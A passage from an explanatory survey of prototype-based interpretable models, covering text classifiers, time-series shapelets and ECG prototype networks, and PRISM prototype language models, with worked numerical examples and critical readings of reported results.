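The display doesn't show which of these mattered. The span alone isn't clearly negative, since someone could also write it about a gripping film that kept them up late. The prototype is reasonable evidence for a negative label if the match was about tone, but if it was about topic, the model might also classify enthusiastic comments on that topic as negative. A developer could test this by changing one feature at a time, for example by replacing the span with "loved watching it for the whole 2 hours" and checking whether the similarity falls.

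A classifier can mislabel a message when one word's usual tone differs from the tone of the whole message. ProtoSiTex labelled an affectionate tweet, "i love ur angry comments", as anger. Nareti and colleagues attribute this error to the word "angry" dominating the prediction.

Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki (2026), in *ProtoSemImage*, try to separate topic from tone by turning documents into pictures. Each word becomes a pixel whose hue represents topic, saturation sentiment and brightness emphasis. Each sentence becomes a row of pixels. The prototypes are pictures of the same kind, and the model aligns their rows with the document's, allowing for differences in length. It then produces separate maps of the differences in topic and sentiment. If a document differs from its prototype in topic but hardly in sentiment, users can see that the two matched mainly on tone.

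Prototypes are less readable in this form because each one starts as the centre of a cluster of document pictures and never has to match a real document. The model can list words that fit a prototype's colours, but it has no original text to show. The model also needs extra training on topic and sentiment labels for the colours to carry their intended meanings.

ProtoSemImage loses a lot of accuracy. On product reviews with ten combinations of topic and sentiment, it was right 41.5 percent of the time, while an ordinary classification head using the same colours reached 62.1 percent. Most of the loss therefore comes from the comparison with prototypes rather than from reducing words to colours. A version with ordinary vector prototypes did slightly worse, at 39.1 percent.

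## Shapelets and prototypes for time series

A time series is a sequence of measurements, such as a recording of a heartbeat or a machine's vibration. Excerpts from a time series are easier to display than excerpts from text, because a program can plot any stretch as a curve. In 2009, well before deep prototype networks existed, Lexiang Ye and Eamonn Keogh introduced shapelets, which are short stretches of curve used to classify time series.

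### Finding the best match

A shapelet is a short subsequence whose best match within a time series helps to tell classes apart. To find that match, a program slides the shapelet along the series, calculates the squared distance at each position and keeps the smallest:

d(s, x) = minⱼ Σₗ (sₗ − xⱼ₊ₗ₋₁)²,

where s is the shapelet, x is the series, j is the starting position and l runs over the points of the shapelet.

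Suppose that faulty machines produce short spikes of vibration, and the shapelet is the spike (0, 3, 0). A faulty machine gives the readings 1, 0, 3, 1, 0, 1 and a normal one gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, 1:

| Position | Faulty machine | Squared distance | Normal machine | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 3) | 19 | (1, 1, 2) | 9 |
| 2 | (0, 3, 1) | 1 | (1, 2, 2) | 6 |
| 3 | (3, 1, 0) | 13 | (2, 2, 1) | 6 |
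| 4 | (1, 0, 1) | 11 | (2, 1, 1) | 9 |

The shapelet's distance is 1 to the faulty machine's series and 6 to the normal machine's. Like ProtoPNet, the shapelet method keeps only the best match, but it compares the measurements themselves instead of embeddings. Programs usually rescale each window first so that a spike's height and baseline don't affect the distance.

### Choosing a threshold

A shapelet classifies series using a distance threshold. Here, series closer to the shapelet than the threshold are classified as faulty. Ye and Keogh choose the threshold with the highest information gain, the amount by which a split reduces uncertainty about the class. They measure uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of each class in a group. An even mix of two classes has an entropy of 1 bit, and a group with only one class has an entropy of 0.

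Suppose four faulty machines have distances of 1, 2, 4 and 8, and four normal ones have distances of 6, 7, 9 and 10. Before the split, the entropy is 1 bit. A threshold of 5 puts three faulty machines on one side, with an entropy of 0, and one faulty and four normal machines on the other, with an entropy of 0.72. The average, weighted by group size, is 5/8 × 0.72 = 0.45, so the gain is 0.55 bits. A threshold of 8.5 would flag all four faulty machines but also two normal ones, and its gain is only 0.31 bits. The program therefore chooses 5 and misses one faulty machine.

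Finding the shapelet takes the most computation. Every subsequence of every training series is a candidate, and 100 series of 500 measurements contain about 12.5 million of them. The search slides each candidate along all 100 series, comparing it at each position. Ye and Keogh reduce the work by abandoning candidates that can no longer beat the best one so far.

The selected shapelet is an excerpt from a real series. There is no encoder, so a plot of the shapelet shows exactly the values the classifier compares.

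### Learned shapelets

In 2014, Josif Grabocka and colleagues replaced the search with training. Their shapelets are lists of adjustable numbers, which the training algorithm changes together with the class weights. The minimum in the distance formula makes this awkward, because it depends on one window and its slope changes abruptly when another window becomes the closest. They therefore use a soft minimum:

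M = Σⱼ dⱼ exp(αdⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(αdⱼ), with α below zero.

The soft minimum is an average of the distances that gives the smallest ones the most weight. For the faulty machine's distances of 19, 1, 13 and 11, it is 1.0005 when α is −1, almost exactly the true minimum of 1. When α is −0.1, it is 6.6 because poor matches still have a large influence.

A learned shapelet need not occur in the data, because training adjusts its values. For example, a small step might change (0, 3, 0) to (0, 3, 0.2) to bring it closer to the faulty machine's best window, (0, 3, 1). The distance falls from 1 to 0.64, but no machine produced a reading of 0.2. After thousands of steps involving many series, the shapelet can be a curve that no machine would produce.

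Learned text prototypes and learned shapelets both come from training, but a text prototype needs a training example to make it readable. A learned shapelet consists of measurements that a program can plot directly, so its faithfulness gap is zero even though it matches no real example. However, an engineer may not recognise the curve.

### From curves to embeddings

Comparing raw measurements works poorly when the same pattern occurs at different speeds. If the spike takes three times as long, the readings become 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. The best squared distance to the shapelet is then 8, so a classifier with a threshold of 5 would label the machine normal. Researchers call this distortion time warping. An older remedy, dynamic time warping, stretches one series to fit another before measuring the distance.

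Deep prototype networks compare embeddings, and training can make the encoder place fast and slow versions of a spike close together. However, a plot then no longer shows everything the model compares.

*Explaining Deep Classification of Time-Series Data with Learned Prototypes* (Gee, Garcia-Olano and colleagues, 2019) is an early example. It used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it, and learned prototypes among the compressed versions. In one task, the model used ten prototypes to sort heart recordings from a neonatal intensive care unit into three grades of bradycardia, an abnormally slow heartbeat. It recognised normal recordings well but often confused mild cases with moderate or severe ones.

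Gee and colleagues displayed each prototype as the recording nearest to it, which only approximates the prototype the classifier uses. They also added a penalty for prototypes that lie close together, which improved diversity and accuracy at several settings. When they made the penalty too strong, the prototypes began to cluster again.

ProSeNet, the recurrent model that shows shortened reviews as prototypes, also classifies heartbeats. Ming and colleagues divided the MIT-BIH arrhythmia database into single beats of five types, using 87,000 to train the model and 21,000 to test it. They started with 30 prototypes and kept 23 after removing those with low class weights.

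| Model | Accuracy | Average precision | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProSeNet | 97.7% | 85.0% | 92.6% |
| Same type of recurrent network without prototypes | 98.0% | 90.0% | 89.3% |
| Convolutional network | 97.5% | 86.3% | 90.0% |

The two recurrent models differ little in accuracy but make different kinds of mistakes. ProSeNet has higher recall, so it finds more of the beats of each type, but it has lower precision, so a larger share of its labels are wrong when all types count equally. A hospital screening for rare beats might accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer of those beats.

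The display works well. Each prototype is a bold curve, with the nearest test beats drawn over it as faint lines. One prototype shows a premature contraction followed by a long pause, and another shows a long flat line where a beat is missing. Ming and colleagues report that two independent cardiologists verified that the prototypes are meaningful. Because the model compares whole beats, readers have little need to search for the part that matched, as they would in a long review.

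### ProtoTSNet: prototypes for many channels

Many time series have several channels, meaning that several sensors record at the same time. Małkus, Bobek and Nalepa (2025), in *ProtoTSNet*, adapt ProtoPNet to such data. They argue that the colour channels of a photograph all matter, whereas a machine may have sensors that record only noise, and mixing them with the useful ones could spoil the prototypes. Their model keeps them apart at first:

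1. It makes 32 copies of the series and blanks out a different random selection of channels in each.
2. A small encoder turns each copy into one new series of the same length.
3. A mixing layer combines the 32 new series using learned weights.
4. The prototype layer compares each prototype with every stretch of the mixed series that has the prototype's length, and keeps the highest similarity.
5. A final layer multiplies the similarities by class weights and adds them up.

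The encoders first learn to reconstruct the series. Training then goes through four cycles of joint training, projection of each prototype onto the nearest training segment, and retraining of the final layer. After projection, each prototype can be plotted as the segment it came from.

The comparison in step 4 still doesn't stretch or compress time. It always compares a 20-step prototype with a 20-step segment, so the encoders have to compensate for any difference in speed.

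The mixing layer also provides an importance score for each channel. For each mixed series, the method adds the weights of all the encoders that receive the channel and takes the absolute value. The channel's score is the sum of these values over all the mixed series. Suppose encoder 1 receives temperature and vibration, and its weights in two mixed series are 0.8 and −0.2. Encoder 2 receives vibration and pressure, with weights of 0.1 and 0.3. Temperature scores 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0, pressure scores 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, and vibration, which both encoders receive, scores |0.8 + 0.1| + |−0.2 + 0.3| = 1.0.

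Vibration would get the same score even if encoder 1 did not use it, because the formula leaves out what happens inside the encoders. Małkus and colleagues warn that scores become inflated when each encoder receives many channels. The scores also describe the model as a whole, so they can't show which sensor mattered for a particular prototype.

### ProtoTSNet's accuracy compared with shapelets

Małkus and colleagues tested ProtoTSNet and seven other methods on the 30 datasets of the UEA archive, a standard collection of multichannel series. ProtoTSNet's average rank was 3.90, where 1 would mean the highest accuracy on every dataset. A shapelet method averaged 4.43. ROCKET, a fast method that produces no explanations, had the best average rank, 2.73.

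ProtoTSNet's lead over the shapelet method depends on how unfinished runs are ranked. The shapelet method ran out of computing resources on five datasets, and Małkus and colleagues gave it the lowest rank on each. On the 25 datasets that both methods completed, shapelets were more accurate on 13, ProtoTSNet on 11, and they tied on one. Average accuracy was 73.7 percent for shapelets and 72.1 percent for ProtoTSNet. ProtoTSNet's advantage is therefore that it can handle larger datasets.

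The differences on single datasets are much larger than these averages suggest:

| Dataset | Channels | ProtoTSNet | Shapelets | ROCKET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EthanolConcentration | 3 | 29.4% | 75.7% | 44.5% |
| Handwriting | 3 | 20.2% | 40.6% | 59.5% |
| Libras | 2 | 90.1% | 87.9% | 90.0% |
| NATOPS | 24 | 94.8% | 85.7% | 88.9% |
| DuckDuckGeese | 1,345 | 68.8% | 43.6% | 52.0% |

Małkus and colleagues suggest that on the first two datasets, fine local details or statistics of the whole series matter more than the medium-length segments ProtoTSNet learns. This shapelet method isn't fully readable either, because it passes its distances to many decision trees.

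ProtoTSNet's prototypes are also not always short. Małkus and colleagues tried several lengths and kept the one with the highest accuracy in cross-validation (repeatedly training on part of the training data and testing on the rest). On ten of the 30 datasets, the chosen length was the entire series. A prototype that long doesn't single out any part of the series, so the explanation is as broad as one from a whole-document prototype in text.

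### Hand movements as prototypes

Libras, a dataset of hand movements from Brazilian sign language, suits ProtoTSNet's display particularly well. Its two channels are the horizontal and vertical position of a hand, so a plot can show the hand's path with the prototype's segment in blue. One prototype is an arch and another is a short zigzag.

For this demonstration, Małkus and colleagues reduced the number of prototypes from ten per class to two and tested a penalty on negative class weights. With a weak penalty, accuracy was 88.3 percent, and the model often treated a resemblance to one sign as evidence against another. With a strong penalty, almost all of the negative weights disappeared and accuracy fell to 85.2 percent. Losing about three points of accuracy seems reasonable in exchange for explanations that contain almost entirely positive evidence, at least when mistakes do little harm.

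They then measured how often the most similar prototype belonged to the correct class. The median over the 15 classes was about 90 percent, but the rate was only 8 percent for one class and 40 percent for another. A user who looked only at the best match for those two signs would usually see a different sign. The median doesn't show this problem, so developers should check each class separately.

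### PDFTime and SoftShape

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype-Guided Classification Sub-Task Decoupling Framework*, give up the plotted segment in favour of accuracy. Their model, PDFTime, uses convolutions of several widths followed by a transformer, and compares the resulting embedding with several prototypes per class by cosine similarity. A class's score combines all of its prototypes:

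s(c) = log Σₖ exp(sim(z, pₖ) / T),

where z is the embedding, pₖ is a prototype of class c, and the temperature T controls how strongly the best match dominates.

Suppose one class has similarities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, and a second has three similarities of 0.6. With T = 0.1, the scores are 9.0 and 7.1, so the first class wins because it has the best single match. With T = 1, the scores are 1.57 and 1.70, so the second class wins. An explanation that shows only the nearest prototype could then point to the class that lost.

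PDFTime's prototypes are running averages. After each batch of training data, the model moves each prototype towards a weighted average of the embeddings from its class. With a setting of 0.99, a prototype keeps 99 percent of its old value and takes 1 percent from the new average. The model never projects the prototypes onto real series. Song, Zhang and colleagues plot prototypes alongside original series and describe the connection as a "direct and lossless link" between the model's reasoning and the signal. This claim is too strong, because many different series could have embeddings near the same average. They acknowledge, as one of the model's limitations, that its feature extraction remains implicit.

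On ten UEA datasets, PDFTime's average accuracy was 78.3 percent, compared with 76.9 percent for the best of nine other models. Most of this lead comes from Handwriting, where PDFTime scored 71.3 percent and the runner-up 61.6 percent. Without that dataset, the lead is about half a point. ProtoTSNet averages 67.2 percent on the same ten datasets in Małkus and colleagues' experiments, so its readable segments may reduce accuracy considerably, although the two papers trained their models differently.

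A more direct test replaces the prototypes and keeps the rest of the network. Average accuracy fell to 75.4 percent with an ordinary linear layer and to 76.1 percent with prototypes learned by gradient descent. Prototypes can therefore improve accuracy, but here the averaging rule contributed more than comparison with prototypes did by itself. All PDFTime experiments used a single random seed, so differences of a point or less may be chance.

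The same paper includes a comparison with SoftShape, a shapelet network that Zhen Liu and colleagues published in 2025. SoftShape encodes short segments of a series and scores how much each contributes to the classification. It merges the low-scoring segments into one instead of discarding them, and further networks then process the result. The scores can highlight parts of a curve, but the model no longer decides by a simple distance and threshold.

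On the 128 single-channel datasets of the UCR archive, PDFTime averaged 94.6 percent accuracy, SoftShape 93.3 percent and ROCKET 84.5 percent. The results for the other models come partly from earlier publications, so differences in how each team split the data could explain some of the ten-point gap between PDFTime and ROCKET.

Song, Zhang and colleagues also report that PDFTime came first on 80 of the 128 datasets, but this count is doubtful. Their detailed results list SoftShape at 61.9 percent on the Plane dataset, where five other methods reach at least 98 percent, and at 100 percent on the dataset in the next row. PatchTST, another rival, goes from 41.1 to 99.5 percent between the same two rows. Some columns are probably shifted by one row, which would barely change the averages but could change which method came first on many datasets.

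### ProtoECGNet: three kinds of prototype for heart recordings

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through several leads, each of which shows it from a different angle. A standard recording has 12 leads, and doctors look for different things depending on the diagnosis. An irregular rhythm shows up in the spacing between beats, often in a single lead. Damage from a heart attack can change the shape of one beat across several leads. Sethi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ProtoECGNet*, built a separate branch for each kind of evidence:

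- **Rhythm:** 16 diagnoses, with prototypes that cover the full ten seconds.
- **Shape:** 52 diagnoses, with prototypes that cover about 0.94 seconds of all 12 leads.
- **Global:** three diagnoses, such as electrolyte disturbances, with prototypes that cover all leads for the full ten seconds.

Two physicians divided the diagnoses into these groups. After training the branches, Sethi and colleagues project every prototype onto a real recording or part of one, then train a final classifier on the similarities to the prototypes from all three branches.

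Patients often have several diagnoses at once, so a rule that pushes the prototypes of different classes apart would also separate those of conditions that tend to occur together. ProtoECGNet adds a contrastive loss that accounts for this overlap. For each pair of diagnoses, it divides the number of recordings with both by the number with at least one. The loss encourages similar prototypes when this ratio is high and different prototypes when it is low.

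Sethi and colleagues used PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 recordings with 71 possible labels. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random recording with a diagnosis gets a higher score than a random recording without it. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Diagnoses | Ordinary network | Prototypes without contrastive loss | Prototypes with contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
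| Rhythm (16) | 0.940 | 0.890 | 0.906 |
| Shape (52) | 0.887 | 0.853 | 0.905 |
| Global (3) | 0.865 | 0.836 | 0.867 |
| All 71 | 0.925 | 0.886 | 0.913 |

Across all 71 diagnoses, the prototype model scores 0.012 lower than the best ordinary network. The gap is largest for rhythm, where prototypes must represent ten seconds of timing with a single vector. The contrastive loss improves the score in every row, but it may make explanations less distinct, because a recording that resembles one diagnosis's prototype will then tend to resemble those of related diagnoses too.

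In one example, the model diagnoses a type of heart attack and displays seconds 5.0 to 5.9 of the new recording next to seconds 8.9 to 9.8 of a training recording, with all 12 leads for both. A doctor can compare the two directly, and no text model offers such a compact side-by-side view of a match.

### ProtoSSL: learning prototypes before the labels

Labelled medical recordings are scarce, and ProtoECGNet has to learn new prototypes whenever the list of diagnoses changes. *ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) first learns 1,000 prototypes from unlabelled ECGs and later attaches them to diagnoses. In the first stage, the model receives pairs of recordings from the same patient. Training encourages the two recordings in a pair to activate the prototypes similarly, and recordings from different patients to activate them differently.

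The second stage needs labels but no further training of the network. For each prototype and diagnosis, it calculates

q = (mean similarity with the diagnosis − mean similarity without it) / √(average of the two variances).

If the means are 0.8 and 0.5 and the variances are 0.04 and 0.02, q is 0.3 / 0.173 = 1.73. An optimisation method then assigns prototypes to diagnoses to maximise the total q, using each prototype at most once. Suppose prototype A has q values of 2.0 for diagnosis 1 and 1.8 for diagnosis 2, while prototype B has 1.5 and 0.2. Assigning the best remaining prototype to each diagnosis in turn, starting with diagnosis 1, would give a total of 2.0 + 0.2 = 2.2. The optimal assignment gives A to diagnosis 2 and B to diagnosis 1, for a total of 1.8 + 1.5 = 3.3.

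Finally, the method projects each prototype onto a training recording that has the prototype's assigned diagnosis and fits a logistic regression to the similarities. Developers can fine-tune the network before projection.

On all six ECG datasets, ProtoSSL with fine-tuning had a higher AUROC than a prototype model trained from scratch, by 0.004 to 0.025. Without fine-tuning, it was slightly better on two and worse on four. ProtoSSL helps most when labels are scarce. On the three datasets whose diagnoses differed most from standard ECG labels, the version without fine-tuning beat both supervised prototype models when there were few labels, including with only 256 recordings.

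Song, Sethi and colleagues also found that the method chose the same prototypes for the same diagnosis across three separate datasets far more often than expected by chance. This is good evidence that the first stage discovers medically relevant shapes without labels, although it can't find shapes absent from the unlabelled recordings.

With 14 prototypes per diagnosis, ProtoSSL performed worse on four of the six datasets than the same encoder trained in the same way without a prototype layer. On EchoNext, which covers 12 heart conditions, raising the number to 83 per condition closed the gap when at least 8,000 labelled recordings were available. But that makes 996 prototypes in total, more than any doctor would look through.

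ProtoSSL's prototypes last one second, and Song, Sethi and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too short for rhythms that involve several beats. At 60 beats per minute, a one-second window contains about one beat, so it can show an oddly shaped beat but not an irregular interval between beats. ProtoECGNet has a separate rhythm branch for this reason.

### Signals outside the plotted window

The match in ProtoECGNet's heart attack example is calculated from more than the 0.9 seconds of signal that the example suggests.

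First, the shape branch slides each prototype along the recording and averages the five highest similarities, but the figure highlights only one window. If the top five are 10, 9, 9, 9 and 8, the model uses 9, and most of that number comes from windows that aren't highlighted. Highlighting all five would easily solve this.

The second is the receptive field, the part of the input that can influence an embedding. The shape branch uses a slightly modified ResNet-18, a common image network. In the standard version, each position in the final layer can depend on 435 input points along one direction, and neighbouring positions are 32 points apart. A prototype spans three positions, so it can depend on 435 + 2 × 32 = 499 points. At 100 measurements per second, that is about five seconds, or half the recording. Points near the middle usually have the most influence, so the highlighted window probably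 matters most, but a reader can't tell how much the neighbouring beats contributed.

ProtoLens avoids the same difficulty in text by encoding the selected span separately, and an ECG model could do this with a one-second window.

Sethi and colleagues' design does not guarantee that the highlighted window contains everything that affected the match, although they call their explanations "faithful by design", as Das and colleagues did with ProtoTEx. One could test this directly by keeping the window, replacing the rest of the recording with normal beats and measuring how much the similarity changes.

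Małkus and colleagues ran a related check on artificial series with 100 steps and three channels. The class affected only the first 40 steps of two channels, and everything else was random. ProtoTSNet, with one 20-step prototype per class, classified every test series correctly. It gave the irrelevant channel a low importance score, and every prototype included part of the informative section.

However, one prototype also covered a substantial stretch of random signal. Małkus and colleagues explain that capturing a small part of the informative pattern was enough to tell the classes apart, so training did not move the prototype further. Someone looking at that plot couldn't tell which of the 20 highlighted steps mattered. The check also examines only where the prototypes lie, so it would not detect an embedding that depends on signals outside the plotted segment.

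### Many channels and curves without names

Plots become less useful as the number of channels grows. ProtoECGNet shows all 12 leads because its shape prototypes cover all 12. In the heart attack example, Sethi and colleagues point to a raised section of the curve in certain leads over the front of the heart, but they say only that the model "appears" to have used it. The display marks only a period of time, so the reader has to work out which leads were responsible.

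*ProtoEEGNet* (2023), which detects brief epilepsy-related discharges in brain recordings, uses prototypes that cover all channels together, because the meaning of one channel depends on the others. Its classes reflect how many of eight experts saw a discharge, so it has prototypes for cases that split the experts evenly as well as for clear ones. This helps a doctor see when a new recording resembles cases that experts found difficult.

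People can't read a plot of a prototype as an explanation when it has hundreds of channels. PEMS-SF, one of the UEA datasets, has 963 channels and 144 time steps, and ProtoTSNet's chosen prototype length covers all 144 time steps. Each prototype therefore corresponds to 138,672 measurements. Channel importance scores could reduce the number of channels to display if each prototype had its own scores.

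Curves also lack the shared vocabulary of text. Anyone who reads "service is really slow" knows what the complaint is about, even without knowing which words mattered. A bump in a vibration signal is meaningful only to an engineer who has learned to associate it with a particular fault. Cardiologists have names for many ECG shapes, so they can often say what two matching beats have in common. In Libras, anyone can see what a curve means once the hand's path is drawn. For most industrial sensors, users would need to know more about each prototype, such as what happened to the machine afterwards.

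## Prototypes inside generative language models

The classifiers described so far choose from a fixed list of labels. A generative language model writes text one token at a time and scores its entire vocabulary for each token. Two designs from 2026 put prototypes inside such models. PRISM uses them to break each prediction into parts, while the Prototype Transformer uses them to carry information from one token to another.

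### Why predicting the next token is harder

A model that labels reviews as positive or negative produces two scores per review, while a language model with a 50,000-token vocabulary produces 50,000 scores at every position, or five million for a 100-token reply.

An ordinary prototype layer would need a class weight for every prototype-token pair. *PRISM* (Ley and Adebayo, 2025) calculates that 2,000 prototypes would need 100 million class weights. The largest PRISM model has 16,384 prototypes, which would need about 819 million, more than half the model's own parameter count. In small experiments, the ordinary layer also took up to three times as long to train to the same level.

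Another difficulty is that several next tokens are usually reasonable. After "She moved to San", the next token could be "Francisco", "Diego" or "Antonio", but a training sentence contains only one of them.

### How PRISM splits up a prediction

Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, keep an ordinary transformer and change only its last step. At each position, the transformer produces an embedding z. An ordinary language model multiplies z by an output matrix W to get its logits, the scores for all possible next tokens. PRISM splits z into pieces first:

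1. It computes the cosine similarity between z and each prototype pᵢ, and sets negative similarities to zero.
2. It keeps the k highest similarities and sets the rest to zero. The results are the activations aᵢ.
3. It adds up the active prototypes to approximate the embedding: ẑ = Σ aᵢpᵢ.
4. It calculates the residual, the part of the embedding that the prototypes miss: r = z − ẑ.
5. It multiplies all the pieces by W, so the logits are Wz = Σ aᵢ(Wpᵢ) + Wr.

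The product Wpᵢ contains the prototype's class weights, one for each token in the vocabulary. These weights are the same in every context. All prototypes share the matrix W, so the model doesn't have to store separate weights for each one.

For example, take the embedding z = (3, 4) and three prototypes, A = (3, 0), B = (0, 4) and C = (−1, 0). Their cosine similarities to z are 0.6, 0.8 and −0.6, so only A and B are active. The approximation is 0.6 × (3, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 4) = (1.8, 3.2), and the residual is (1.2, 0.8). If W contains the row (1, 0.5) for the token "help" and (0, 1) for "bit", the logits split up like this:

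| Token | From A | From B | From the residual | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "help" | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| "bit" | 0 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 4.0 |

The prototypes supply most of both logits, but only 0.2 of the 1.0 by which "help" leads. The residual supplies the other 0.8, so a residual that is small compared with the logits can still decide between two close candidates.

Ley and colleagues give an example from a model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The prompt ends "even if something breaks, it can be fixed with a little". One prototype mainly supports "bit", as in the phrase "a little bit". Another supports practical words such as "help" and "work", and a third supports "love", "care" and "effort". Sixteen prototypes are active, and the display groups twelve of them with the residual in a column called "Other".

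Ley and Adebayo say they keep activations non-negative so that explanations rely on resemblance, without evidence of the form "this does not look like that". The model only partly achieves this. A prototype's class weight for a token can be negative, so resemblance to a prototype can still count against a token.

### Training the prototypes

PRISM's training objective has four losses:

- **Cross-entropy** rewards the model for giving a high probability to the actual next token.
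- **Reconstruction loss** is the average squared length of the residual, ‖z − ẑ‖². It pushes the prototypes to account for as much of the embedding as possible.
- **R₁** = −(1/K) Σᵢ maxₜ aₜᵢ, where K is the number of prototypes and aₜᵢ is the activation of prototype i at position t. It pulls each prototype towards the nearest token embedding in the batch, like the evidence loss in earlier models.
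- **R₂** = −(1/T) Σₜ maxᵢ aₜᵢ, where T is the number of positions. It pulls each token embedding towards its nearest prototype, like the clustering loss.

Step 4 subtracts the prototypes' part from z and step 5 adds it back, so the logits always equal Wz. Replacing every prototype with a random vector after training would therefore leave the generated text the same but completely change the explanations. The prototypes affect the text only through training, when the last three losses shape the embeddings.

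The contributions therefore add up correctly for any set of prototypes, even useless ones. The prototypes' usefulness depends on how well they predict the next token without the residual and how closely they correspond to training text.

### Why PRISM has no projection step

PRISM does not project its prototypes onto training examples. Ley and colleagues argue that a position in a training text has only one observed next token, while its embedding usually represents several possible ones. They therefore treat a prototype as the centre of a cluster of similar contexts and leave projection for future work.

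The argument isn't entirely convincing, because projection would replace a prototype with the embedding of a real context, which also represents a range of next tokens. The model would still use that whole range, even though the reader would see a text with only one continuation.

Without projection, a prototype may not match any real token embedding, which leaves a faithfulness gap. Ley and colleagues measure this gap by finding each prototype's highest cosine similarity to any token embedding in a large sample of text, then averaging over the prototypes. In the models trained on web text, this average was between about 0.94 and 1.00. A cosine of 0.94 is an angle of about 20 degrees, so the prototypes point in nearly the same direction as real embeddings. However, cosine similarity does not account for length, and a prototype twice as long makes contributions twice as large.

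### How much the residual carries

Ley and colleagues removed the residual or the prototypes from TinyStories models with 124 million parameters and measured how much worse the predictions became. The table converts their results into perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The last column measures how specific the prototypes are by averaging the actual next token's rank in the active prototypes' class weights, with more weight on prototypes that contribute more.

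| Active prototypes (k) | Perplexity | Perplexity without the residual | Average rank of the next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.5 | 9.1 | 5.3 |
| 16 | 3.5 | 6.6 | 15.4 |
| 32 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 44.3 |
| 64 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 43.1 |

With k = 16, removing the prototypes raised perplexity to about 11,000, and the prototypes supplied 94 percent of the positive support for the correct token. The prediction therefore depends mostly on the prototypes, but the remaining part still matters, since perplexity almost doubles without it.

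The table also shows that with fewer active prototypes, each one is more specific and the explanation is shorter, but more of the prediction depends on the unexplained residual. For example, in a story about a dragon, the top prototype favoured "story", "bird" and "and" when k was 16, and "dragon", "knight" and "king" when k was 8.

These tests used simple stories with a predictable vocabulary. For models trained on web text, Ley and colleagues report how closely the prototypes reconstruct the embeddings, but not how much worse the predictions become without the residual.

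Adding prototypes to an already trained model works less well than training with them from scratch. When Ley and colleagues attached the prototype layer to an ordinary TinyStories model and trained only the last parts, the prototypes supplied 60 to 72 percent of the positive support. Their average similarity to the nearest token embedding was at most 0.47, compared with 0.99 for PRISM trained from scratch. Developers who want well-grounded prototypes would therefore have to train a new language model.

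### How prototypes differ from sparse dictionary features

Steps 1 to 4 resemble a sparse dictionary, a method that describes each embedding as a sum of a few learned vectors, called features. A common version is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that researchers train on the embeddings of an already trained model. It learns features that reconstruct those embeddings well, but the features don't have to be near any real embedding.

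Suppose many embeddings lie near (1, 1). A dictionary could represent them as the sum of two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), even if no token has an embedding close to either. A prototype would represent a typical embedding, near (1, 1), so a user could look up the texts around it.

Ley and colleagues tested the difference by training a model without R₁ and R₂. The average similarity between each learned vector and its nearest token embedding was 0.18, compared with 0.99 for PRISM, and perplexity was almost the same. In a sentence about a birthday cake, the dictionary's top feature favoured "tiger", "gorilla" and "child", while PRISM's top prototype favoured "cake", "pastry" and "batter".

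PRISM is still partly a dictionary, because it represents each embedding as a sum of many prototypes. Many of these prototypes seem to be general-purpose. In the TinyStories model with 1,024 prototypes, 73 percent of random pairs of tokens shared at least one of their 16 active prototypes. If the model activated 16 prototypes at random for each token, about 22 percent would.

### Accuracy compared with ordinary language models

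Ley and colleagues trained PRISM and ordinary models with the same transformer design on 10 billion tokens. Accuracy is the average over seven multiple-choice tests, without any training on those tests:

| Training text | Parameters | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, PRISM | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 124M | 44.23% | 42.91% | 21.45 | 23.56 |
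| FineWeb-Edu | 350M | 46.20% | 44.88% | 17.83 | 20.22 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 760M | 47.35% | 45.22% | 16.18 | 18.38 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.6B | 48.89% | 48.95% | 15.24 | 15.96 |
| Nemotron | 1.6B | 49.67% | 47.32% | 15.50 | 17.90 |

(The parameter counts leave out the prototypes, which bring the smallest model to about 130 million.)

PRISM's accuracy is at most 2.4 percentage points below the ordinary model's, but random guessing would score about 36 percent on these tests. On Nemotron, the ordinary model scores about 14 points above guessing and PRISM about 12, so PRISM loses roughly a sixth of the ordinary model's gain over guessing. PRISM needed 50 billion tokens, five times as many, to match the ordinary model's accuracy.

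The tie at 1.6 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu may be due to better settings rather than to prototypes no longer hurting performance in larger models. That model came from a later run with 16,384 prototypes and 32 active at a time, whereas the three smaller ones had 8,192 prototypes and 256 active.

At the largest size, the prototypes add only 1.7 percent to the number of parameters and slow training by only 2.7 percent. But all of these models are small. The largest is about the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

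### Tracing predictions to training data

PRISM's main purpose is training-data attribution, or estimating which training examples made an output more likely. The direct method is to remove an example, retrain the model and compare, but this is impractical for millions of examples. Influence functions instead estimate the effect from gradients, which describe how each example changes the model's parameters during training. EK-FAC is an established way to approximate this calculation for large models.

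In December 2025, Ley and Adebayo described a simpler approach, in which PRISM looks up a stored list of the training contexts nearest to each active prototype. This takes almost no computation, but the contexts most similar to a prototype are not necessarily the ones that influenced the prediction most.

The 2026 paper instead adapts influence functions to the prototypes. The score of training position s for a prediction q is

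S(s, q) = Σᵢ uᵢ · gᵢ, summed over the prototypes active at s.

Here gᵢ describes how the training position pushes prototype i, and uᵢ describes how moving that prototype would affect the prediction. If 16 prototypes are active at a training position, the sum has only 16 terms. A program can also store most of what it needs for each position in advance.

The calculation of uᵢ must account for prototypes that are often active together, because moving one changes the best position for the others. The clustering losses make this easier by reducing this overlap. In a TinyStories model with 4,096 prototypes, these losses lowered the condition number, which measures how much a calculation can magnify errors, from about 62 million to 456. A shortcut that treats each prototype separately then works fairly well.

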